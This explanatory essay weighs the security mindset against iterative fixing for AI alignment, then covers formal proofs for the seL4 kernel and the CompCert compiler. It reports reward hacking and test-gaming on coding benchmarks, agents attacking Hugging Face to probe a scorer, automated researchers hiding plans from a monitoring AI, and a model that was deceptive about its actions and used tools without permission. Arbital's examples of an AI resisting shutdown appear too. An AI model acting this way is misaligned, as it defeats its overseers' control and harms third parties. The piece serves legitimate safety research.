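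The reply was that getting Y usually happens. Evolution selected people for reproducing their genes, yet they have no explicit drive to do so and need education even to understand the idea. A capable system that pursued Y might also pretend to pursue X. Its developers would then learn little from its passing their tests, just as an amateur learns little from failing to break his own code. This does resemble cryptography, but it only matters if training is likely to produce such a system, and the evolutionary comparison is weak support for that. Pope objects that evolution could only shape the human learning process, while training adjusts a network's learned behaviour directly.

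### Pope's objection to the analogy

Pope thinks the security mindset rests on the premise that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to which alignment work will prove difficult or valuable, and he sees no reason to believe this. He argues that most fields aren't like security, which is why people find the mindset so counterintuitive. If it worked well elsewhere, many more people would already have it. As an example, he imagines an absurd parenting manual on how to provably give your children exactly the goals you intend. Raising children is also the only experience anyone has of forming the values of a general intelligence, so he distrusts an approach that would be so inappropriate for parenting.

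Pope's central point is that a security engineer faces an opponent who adapts. If a defence blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, the attackers will switch to the remaining 1 per cent, and the defence will soon block almost nothing. A training method that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, doesn't adapt to defeat the method. He grants that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but one that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with the research meant to prevent it.

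He also denies that good values require resistance to every possible attack. Enough pain or hunger could make any person act badly, but we don't conclude that everybody is misaligned. He would instead judge a system by whether it moves towards or away from situations that would corrupt it. Users attack chatbots with strange prompts, but ChatGPT wasn't steering ordinary conversations towards prompts that would make it break its own rules. Pope also gave GPT-4 an imaginary case in which it might be vulnerable to such an attack through cameras. In about a fifth of its answers it said it couldn't control the cameras, and in about half of the others it chose to turn them off. These answers are weak evidence of what a system would do in a real case.

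Pope recommends using methods that don't create hostile intelligences. This is the same as Arbital's rule, and he acknowledges that Yudkowsky wants it too. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about how hard the rule is to follow.

In the discussion below Pope's post, one reader argued that security differs from other engineering because the system is "thinking back", and that an AI plainly does think. Pope answered that a misaligned AI would think back, but the laws that govern training don't. The reader agreed that training isn't trying to trick anyone. But training does search for a program that scores well on a given objective and set of examples. The reader believed that most choices of objective and examples would lead to a misaligned AI, so developers need the security mindset when they make those choices, before there is any AI to think back.

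Pope thought researchers had already made enormous progress on this, mainly by starting from large models trained on a lot of text. That training biases the models towards what people usually mean, so they can learn the intended rule from a few imperfect examples. The two sides could therefore agree completely about adversaries and still disagree about how many training set-ups lead to a good result. That question is about how networks generalise, so computer security can't settle it.

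The same reader argued that the security mindset does apply to child-rearing, citing childproofing and Direct Instruction, a teaching method that selects examples so that pupils will infer the right rule. Childproofing protects children from hazards in the house and has little to do with their values. Direct Instruction supports the argument better, because teachers who use it consider what wrong rule would also fit the examples.

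Pope's 99 per cent is also ambiguous. If it means that one training run in a hundred goes wrong, and developers train a hundred advanced systems independently, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 63 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what one bad system can do. If it means that a single system behaves well in 99 per cent of situations, the danger depends on whether anything steers it towards the other 1 per cent. A commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, who broadly agreed with Pope, concluded that safety would require very low failure rates even with no adversary present, because a random failure could create an adversary. The commenter was also assuming that AI would improve gradually, and would have been much less optimistic about a sudden jump.

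### Tolerant networks and remembered failures

Pope adds that neural networks don't behave like the systems that security engineers protect. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers in some networks with little loss of performance. They can record how a network's weights change when it learns a task, then add those changes to another copy to give it the same skill. Doubling a model's size usually improves it. In a password system, by contrast, a salt is nearly useless if it is added after hashing instead of before. Another critic of the mindset observed that one flipped bit can crash a program, while losing some random weights barely affects a network.

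All of this is good evidence that networks tolerate changes that nobody chose for their effect. But as the one-kilobyte example showed, a system can be safe against random inputs and still fail when someone selects the inputs to break it. Chatbots tolerate random damage, yet users who searched for prompts that would get a chatbot to break its rules found them.

Keeping an ability is also different from keeping an aim. Yudkowsky often compares alignment to rocket science, and Pope replied that a rocket explodes if you double its fuel tanks at random. One reader answered that the comparison was about steering, and that a rocket with one of its navigation figures doubled will miss the moon however well its engines work. A network that still writes good code after a change has kept its skill, but we can't infer from that what it will use the skill for. Pope's examples do count against a cruder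 version of the analogy, in which any small error in an AI must be disastrous. But Schneier's mindset never depended on brittle programs, since one of his examples was an ant farm.

Another criticism is that security professionals have a reason to list every possible failure. They will look foolish if they dismiss a danger that later proves real, but everybody will have forgotten a false warning in three years. An observer who hears only from them will therefore think the world more dangerous than it is. A participant in the discussion *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* pointed out that computer security corrects for this by giving credit only for failures that somebody can demonstrate. The participant wrote that, by this standard, alignment researchers had almost nothing to show except goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming (satisfying the wording of an objective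 but not its purpose), which they had demonstrated only in toy systems.

It is reasonable to ask for demonstrations. But the description of the evidence is now out of date.

### Do AI systems exploit flaws without an attacker?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a programming agent might alter the tests used to grade its code. The agent needs only a target, a flaw in how success is measured, and enough ability to find that flaw, so reward hacking can happen without an outside attacker.

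*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks done with software tools and measured how often each model exploited a flaw. The rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. GPT-4o's rate was 0.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially in the harder versions.

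R1-Zero, which had the highest rate, exploited flaws about 23 times as often as DeepSeek-V3, whose rate was 0.6 per cent. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from V3 using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of AI go wrong, calls this comparison suggestive but warns against using differences between models to draw conclusions about larger models in general.

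*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a possible explanation. If training rewards only a correct final answer, guessing an answer and checking it always beats giving up, and the reward doesn't distinguish an answer the model derived from one it found by a shortcut. The study presents this as a conjecture and suggests testing it with a controlled training experiment. If it is right, the pressure to exploit flaws comes from training, which Pope correctly describes as having no hostile intent.

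Programming agents show the same behaviour. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three companies' coding agents on 154 problems, nine of them ambiguous. All three agents hacked some of the unambiguous problems. Hacking was far more common on the ambiguous ones, though nine problems are too few for a precise estimate. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), eight models attempted twenty coding tasks three times each, and apparent hacking occurred on all but two. More models tended to attempt hacks on tasks at the limit of what they could solve. The counts need some caution because the study classes one recurring pattern, inspecting the build system, as ordinary engineering in a task that required it.

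An agent can also learn to hack while it works. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of text games that contained an exploitable flaw, and let them remember earlier games. Three models, with 20 runs each, often needed several games to discover the flaw. After exploiting it once, they almost always did so again. Two other models never hacked in this set-up.

The results support the claim that optimisation finds flaws without an attacker, in commercial systems as well as toy ones. They don't support the idea that more capable models must exploit flaws more often. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* with no recorded exploit, while GPT-4o completed 79.5 per cent and exploited a few. *EvilGenie* found no significant trend in exploits over time across all models, and a fall among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became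 more capable. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but a baseline test of one model on a small set of tasks can't establish that. A zero on a benchmark also covers only the flaws that its designers put there or knew how to detect. The differences between companies fit Pope's view that the choice of training method has a large effect, but they also fit his critic's view, because somebody has to make that choice with the possible failures in mind.

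### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and about 700 took part in the attack. The attack was not part of their assigned tasks, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised this.

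Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by a wish to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the benchmark. They still tried to get a passing score, and because they expected the scorer to check whether they had succeeded in the intended way, they tried to find out how it worked.

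Nobody outside OpenAI was directing the agents, and the events METR describes don't require them to have been hostile to Hugging Face, whose systems were a possible source of information about a score. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant when he put optimisation ahead of adversaries as a concern. The victim was a real company, which answers the complaint about toy systems. Pope said in 2023 that ChatGPT wasn't the one looking for a way round the rules, which is harder to say of these agents.

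The incident is weaker evidence about AI in general. The benchmark required the agents to break into software, so attacking a computer was a much smaller step for them than it would be for an agent that manages a pharmacy. They also had no honest way to pass the impossible tasks. METR's conclusion about motive depends largely on the agents' written reasoning. That reasoning was in more than a thousand transcripts, which were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. One incident also isn't enough to estimate how often other training methods would produce the same behaviour.

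It does show what was wrong with the safety story for the test, which depended on the agents being unable to communicate and, less obviously, on every task having a legitimate solution. The second assumption looks like a matter of benchmark quality, so an engineer thinking only about outside attackers would have had little reason to treat it as a security issue.

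## Why build alignment in from the start instead of patching failures?

After the Hugging Face incident, some repairs are obvious, such as removing the impossible tasks and closing the channel the agents used to communicate. These repairs are worth making. The argument for building alignment in from the start is that they leave the AI with the same reason to misbehave, so it may find another way, and a more capable AI will find more.

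### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* makes this argument with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. When its programmers make it more capable, it plans to give people heroin. They notice in time and take 100 points off any plan in which the AI administers heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it thinks about inventing a new one. When they penalise all mind-altering drugs, it plans to build a separate machine to give people heroin, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run advertisements persuading people to take it.

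The penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the AI switches to the option with the next-highest score. Suppose heroin scores 90, cocaine 89 and telling jokes 20. If the penalty lowers heroin's score to −10, the AI picks cocaine rather than jokes. Cocaine is the "nearest unblocked strategy" because whatever made heroin score well applies to it too.

In Arbital's story, the programmers penalise the advertisements, the AI goes back to the rubbish, and the programmers think they have solved the problem. But the AI may just not be able to think of anything else yet. It later becomes so capable that nobody can edit its goal against its will, and then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

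According to Arbital, not every program is likely to have this problem. If a programmer forbids a noughts-and-crosses program to play in the centre, they can check that none of the other eight squares serves the same purpose. Chess has far too many positions to check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so programmers don't have to keep correcting its goal. The problem arises when an AI searches more options than anyone can list for ways to achieve a goal that only approximates what people value.

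A second article, Arbital's *Patch resistance*, describes an AI that deletes the code for its off switch because it can't achieve its goal while it is off. When the programmers penalise that, it writes a function that restarts it after each shutdown. When they penalise running after a shutdown, it builds another AI to carry on its work. The happiness patches failed because what people value is too complicated for a short list of corrections, whereas the off-switch patches fail because staying switched on helps with almost any goal, which gives the AI a reason to get round each new rule.

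The same article gives a precedent from the history of AI. Researchers once tried to write logical rules for a burglar alarm that earthquakes could also set off. An alarm suggests a burglar, and an earthquake causes an alarm, but an alarm during an earthquake doesn't suggest a burglar. Such rules needed endless exceptions. Later researchers represented burglars and earthquakes as two separate causes of the alarm, and the right conclusions followed without special cases. This is hopeful because it means a growing pile of patches can be a sign that a better design exists, though it doesn't show that one exists for human values.

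A commenter named Paul accepted most of the heroin argument, but thought it unlikely that anyone would build an AI to maximise one thing with a list of exceptions, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He therefore took the story as a reason to avoid one kind of design, not as a forecast about AI in general. The reply was that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a wide range of options, even if their designers began with another plan. Today's language models are closer to what Paul had in mind, since nobody writes out their goals as a formula. But developers use reinforcement learning to reward them for results and penalise the shortcuts they catch, which is much more like the heroin story.

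### Failures that testing doesn't reveal

The second of MIRI's dialogues is about a start-up that wants to build drones that buy and sell goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. He is already testing the drones to make sure they don't crash or give out too much money, and he doesn't see what more caution would add.

Yudkowsky argues that ordinary testing finds the bugs that occur often enough to affect a significant fraction of users. A company can fix all of those and ship a product that works every day, but still leave faults that only a deliberate search would find. After enough rounds of testing and fixing, most of the remaining faults are of this kind.

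He thinks fixing bugs as they appear is probably better for a product that isn't connected to the Internet, handles no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone. He suggests that even the drones might have been all right if the company could repay everything its customers might lose in a day, and if somebody checked paper receipts daily and would notice a problem in time. So patching is reasonable if the damage from a failure is limited and people discover it early.

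An advanced AI might meet neither condition. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which presents online material for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains why a failure might be impossible to reverse. ("Corrigibility" means willingness to accept correction.) If somebody offered you a pill that would make you want to commit murder, you would refuse it, even though you would be happy about the murders afterwards, because you would judge the pill by your current values. An AI with a bad goal would have the same reason to stop its developers from giving it a better one, and if it were capable enough to succeed, they would not get another chance to correct it.

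Developers would still have had many attempts with weaker systems, but it is unclear how much those would teach them about a much more capable one. According to Arbital, whatever developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one. Nobody can fully test this prediction without building the more capable system.

### The logistic success curve

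Topaz's investor asks whether some security advice could at least raise the project's chance of success from 0 to 10 per cent. Yudkowsky replies that chances don't usually move like that, because improvements multiply the odds instead of adding percentage points. If o is the odds in favour of success, the chance of success is

p = o / (1 + o)

He puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1, a chance of about 0.0001 per cent. Advice that made the odds five times better would bring them to 200,000 to 1 against, or 0.0005 per cent. But for a project with a 15 per cent chance, the same fivefold improvement would raise the odds from about 0.18 (15 to 85) to 0.88, a chance of 47 per cent.

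| Chance before | Chance after a fivefold gain in odds |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 98% |

The chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of the odds, almost flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky uses this curve to argue against adding a safety adviser to a project whose leaders don't think about security. The adviser would have to win an argument over every inconvenient measure. He thinks such a project needs someone with the security mindset at the cofounder level or above, and that effort is better spent on projects already on the steep part of the curve.

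The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting odds, which Yudkowsky takes from a second-hand description of one man's attitude. To justify a million to one, he would have to make a million such judgements and be wrong only about once. Suppose instead that he is 90 per cent sure of that figure and gives a 10 per cent chance that the project's real chance of success is 15 per cent. The fivefold gain then adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of success on average, nearly all of it from the less likely 15 per cent case. That could be well worth having if failure would be a disaster.

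### What secure design costs

Yudkowsky estimates that a new kind of system takes at least two years longer to build securely, or 50 per cent longer, whichever is less. A one-year project would need at least six more months, and a ten-year project at least two more years. He calls this "a very, very optimistic lower bound", and he assumes that the careful and careless projects have the same people, tools and resources.

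The investor hopes careful engineers might work so cleanly that they finish first. He doubts it, because checking takes time, and anyone who finds a fast way to work carefully can go faster still by skipping the care. A secure system also has to do less. He says OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular general-purpose operating system, does, because OpenBSD's developers can't review that much code to their standard.

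These figures are his own judgement, and a clever design can reduce the effort required. He says every part an attacker can reach, even indirectly, must be robust. But Qubes, another operating system, runs programs in separate compartments, so to a first approximation only the software that separates them has to be correct. That reduction in effort also comes from designing for security at the start.

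If building AI carefully takes longer, competition favours developers who take less care. A commenter on the dialogue argued that the first advanced AI is likely to come from a group that worried less about safety, because several groups are trying to build it, they differ in how much they worry, and some believe that whoever gets there first will dominate. Anyone who accepts the case for building alignment in from the start therefore also needs a way to stop competitors from skipping that work.

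### Why proof enters the argument

Proof appealed to Yudkowsky because small risks build up over a long argument, as they do when an AI's code is rewritten a thousand times. If an informal argument has ten thousand steps, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has about one chance in 22,000 of being right. In a 2005 comment that MIRI reprinted, he wrote that in a checked proof with consistent axioms "there are no independent sources of failure". A fault in the proof checker could still ruin the result, but that risk doesn't grow with each extra step.

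Yudkowsky knew that such proofs would be hard to find. He wrote that no known algorithm could, by itself, prove a processor design correct within the age of the universe. Instead, people choose the intermediate results, and a machine can then verify the proof. He hoped that an AI would do the same for changes to its own code, once it could reason deductively at least as well as a human mathematician.

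By 2013, MIRI was making a much stronger claim about advanced AI: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The post containing this slogan gives no evidence for it. Its examples are encryption schemes that turned out to be less secure than their proofs suggested, which shows only that a proved design may fail. MIRI was careful to disclaim any absolute guarantee, because nobody can be completely certain that a specification captures everything that matters or that a proof has no mistakes. Its staff therefore tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly".

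The post also says that MIRI didn't necessarily expect to verify a whole AGI. Perhaps only the top layer, which controls the rest, would be suitable for proof. Even a successful AGI would then be mostly unproved, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the slogan.

The strong claim has some support if an AI rewrites itself thousands of times and nothing corrects changes to its goals. But the system might compare each version with the last and undo bad rewrites, or developers might not let it rewrite itself at all. OpenBSD, Yudkowsky's own example of secure software, relies on unusually careful review, not a proof of the whole system. The slogan reflects how difficult MIRI thought the problem was, but "definitely" is a much stronger claim than MIRI had justified.

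### The case for learning from failures

The main argument for iteration is that designers don't know enough at the beginning. In 2005 the investor Paul Graham advised start-ups to leave heavy-duty security until later, because they write their first software to find out what the software should be. The investor in MIRI's dialogue similarly argues that until the company knows how people use its drones, any security plan will be guesswork and probably wrong.

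Yudkowsky accepts that the company's plan will be wrong, and he expects the company to learn as it goes. He still wants a plan beforehand, because it records what the company is assuming and which results would show that an assumption is false.

PayPal is a counterexample to his pessimism about founders like Topaz. The company didn't know at first that it would have to deal with fraud, and it succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud. A commenter on the dialogue, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, thought that banks were also behaving sensibly when they accepted some fraud every year rather than spending far more to prevent it, because the losses are a tiny part of their costs.

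Another commenter described a medical equipment company that started taking security seriously late. It put one of its development managers in charge, sent him to training courses and hacker conferences, and let him hire consultants. After some years he could tell good security people from bad ones. This is some evidence that organisations can acquire the mindset, but the company had years to do it. PayPal and the banks had an advantage too, because fraud usually came as many separate losses that they could count and survive. Also, a payments company that fraud had put out of business in its first year would not have become a famous example.

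AI companies argue for iteration. OpenAI's *Safety at every step* says the company uses real-world feedback to make its AI safer and that building safe AI "isn't one and done". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes its changes to testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field". This approach makes sense because millions of users will do things with a model that no designer would have imagined, and it is better to find out what goes wrong while models are too weak to do much damage. Developers who wait for a complete theory don't get this information.

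But OpenAI's framework makes an exception similar to Yudkowsky's. It prioritizes capabilities that could cause severe harm that is "instantaneous or irremediable". It requires safeguards before the company deploys a system that reaches the High level, and also during development for a system that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI and Yudkowsky therefore agree that trial and error is wrong for some systems, but disagree about which ones and how much preparation is enough.

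Learning from deployment also requires people to watch for failures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects competition to push companies to give AI systems more autonomy and to remove people from the process once those people stop contributing to it. Fewer people would then be there to notice a failure.

### Automated fixes for ten known failures

Until recently, the speed of iteration depended on how fast human researchers could invent and test fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents, choosing ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research and proposed ways to retrain a small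 open model. After about 30 minutes of training per attempt, the agents saw the score and tried again.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the fix had closed. It combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any of them shows no improvement, so the agents couldn't get a good score by repairing the model's behaviour on only one test. A fix that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. A fix also failed the evaluation if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

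The agents reduced all ten failures but didn't eliminate them. Their fixes also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and, in almost every case, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The fixes still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving each of them up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how well the agents did. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of repeated attempts than for the agents' judgement.

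In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. The winning fix used only about 2,400 training examples.

This is strong evidence that iteration works on failures people can already measure. When Chen and colleagues had the agents improve a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, which is consistent with Arbital's view of narrow patches. It did carry over when the agents had to improve several different benchmarks, which shows that developers can start from observed failures and still get a fix that generalizes beyond them.

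But the tests on larger models don't settle what happens as capability grows. The researchers applied each method afresh to the larger model, rather than repairing a model, making it much more capable and checking whether the repair survived. They say they haven't tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also warn that agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark, and that progress would be slower on failures that appear only over days of work.

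The automated researchers also needed watching. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but some had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their code. None of the fixes reported in the study came from cheating. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might interfere with the scoring itself.

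### Nine thousand papers on one problem

Being able to measure a failure doesn't mean anyone can fix it. Nicholas Carlini gave an example from his own field in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. An attacker can change a photograph of a cat so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier that labelled the original a cat with 88 per cent confidence labels the altered version guacamole with 99 per cent confidence. Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on this problem in ten years and, in Carlini's view, made very limited progress.

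Many of the proposed defences failed as soon as somebody tested them properly. Carlini showed one from a leading security conference whose classifier was right 92 per cent of the time on ordinary images. When he changed one character in the defence's test code, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 5 per cent. The best defences improved steadily up to 2020, then levelled off for four years.

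This should worry supporters of iteration, because conditions were so favourable. Failures did no harm, anybody could publish a fix, and an expert like Carlini could tell within two days whether it worked. He thinks alignment researchers have a harder task. They can't write a formula to determine whether a model has given instructions for building a bomb, so they may not know which of their defences have failed. An audience member asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might, since there are far fewer possible changes, but he thought nobody knew how to check.

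Carlini's attackers could see the whole model and change any part of the image. An AI might behave well even if it couldn't resist an attacker with that much power, as Pope argued about people and extreme pain. Carlini doesn't say that alignment is hopeless. His design advice to researchers is to choose a version of the problem that doesn't require them to solve his field's problem first.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the call for safety cases

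In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its leading model, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it also pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

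Supporters of iteration can fairly call this a success, because tests found the problem and OpenAI didn't release the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as routine. The company hoped to use the same underlying model for further training, which would be another round of iteration.

But the new version was worse than the old one at some things. Iteration is much less reassuring if one round of training can undo an earlier round's gains, especially when the fault is deception, which makes other faults harder to find. It's impossible to tell from one model how often this happens, and the account of what went wrong comes from OpenAI.

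The same week, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A safety case is close to what Yudkowsky calls a safety-story, with the evidence attached and other people checking it. It doesn't have to contain a mathematical proof.

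The idea wasn't new to AI companies. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes an existing commitment to "develop an affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the developer has reduced them. OpenAI was now asking for this argument before training continued, because its agents had done harm before release.

OpenAI's guidelines combine both approaches. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean up training tasks so that they don't reward hacks, penalise models that exploit the test environment, and track whether models can tell when they are being tested. A monitoring system should be able to pause a run before it does damage. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and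 that any one of them should be able to stop the run. This veto partly meets Yudkowsky's demand that security people have real authority. Penalising each exploit that developers catch is the kind of patch Arbital warns about, but cleaning up the tasks removes some of the reason to cheat.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the model inside or outside the company.

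### What has followed since October 2026

OpenAI had already stopped training its most capable models when it published the guidelines. On 20 September, one of them had used a configuration fault to get limited Internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training restarted on 1 October with more safeguards and no Internet access. METR and Redwood Research nevertheless found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

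In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepted that this would slow its releases. During research, though, it relies heavily on isolating and monitoring its models for safety, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Arbital would accept such containment only as a backup.

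OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape from the training environment, to find weaknesses before another model does. Yudkowsky's rule is never to run a search that will hurt people if it succeeds. OpenAI can reply that its models may run such searches anyway, as they did in July, and that it is better to run them under supervision. That is reasonable if the outer layers hold when an inner one fails. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This helps against a failure that takes minutes to do harm, if somebody notices it.

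Outsiders are beginning to examine these arguments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside OpenAI with access to unreleased models and training data. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. The same week, California sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

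OpenAI's halt in September lasted 11 days. The Greek site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Both delays are short compared with the extra time Yudkowsky estimated secure design would take, but OpenAI said its delay had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

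On 30 November, OpenAI therefore proposed industry-wide standards. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before its models passed each new capability threshold, so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind careless ones. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom notes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare, that outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published, and that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

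## What have proofs achieved for ordinary software?

A mathematical proof is the strongest evidence a safety case could contain, provided that it covers the right thing. Most experience with such proofs comes from conventional software. Engineers have proved that an operating-system kernel and a compiler meet their specifications, and others have then tried hard to make systems built on these proofs fail.

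### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it is kept as small as possible and things like device drivers run as ordinary programs outside it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel always follows its specification.

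The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the effect of every request a program can make, without explaining how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the kernel's C code, which the team translated into the logic of the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. They proved that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows. A wide class of properties proved about the abstract specification must then hold for the C code too. This helps because the abstract specification is a third as long as the code when both are in the same notation.

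The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request, even one an attacker has carefully constructed. Random testing could never establish this, for the same reason it would miss the bad inputs in Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte example.

The proof took much more work than the kernel itself. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions for one type of processor), while the proof has 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof would fill 3,500 printed pages and covers 7,500 of the lines of C, leaving out the code that starts the machine. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which nine went on general tools and 11 on seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected that a second kernel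 of this kind would need only six person-years of proof, so the whole project would take about twice as much work as building a similar kernel with no proof.

Before verification started in earnest, student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code. Verification found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or updates that somebody had forgotten to make everywhere, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. In one case, the hardware returned 255 to signal that no device needed attention, but one piece of code checked for zero.

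The proof also makes the kernel harder to change. When Klein and colleagues added a feature that altered less than 5 per cent of the code, it broke assumptions used elsewhere in the proof, and the repair took about a person-year, 17 per cent of the original effort. A small, separate feature took less than a person-week. The effort therefore depends on how many other parts a change affects, which is a discouraging precedent for systems that developers retrain every few months.

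In 2009, the team still assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the cache management and the hardware were all correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, that the binary code, which the processor runs, correctly implements the C code, so compiler bugs could no longer invalidate the result. Yudkowsky would recognise removing the need to trust the compiler as deep security.

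### CompCert and an independent bug hunt

A compiler translates the source code people write into code a processor can run, so a bug in it can break a program that has been proved correct. Xavier Leroy, a computer scientist at the French institute INRIA, built a C compiler called CompCert and proved that its translation preserves the program's behaviour. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports that this took four person-years and 50,000 lines of Coq, which served as both the programming language and the proof checker.

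Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states the theorem as follows. Let S be a source program and C the code that the compiler produces from it. Let B be an observable behaviour, which includes whether the program ever stops and everything it reads and writes on the way. Write S ⇓ B to mean that S runs with behaviour B. Then, for every B except those in which the program "goes wrong",

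if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

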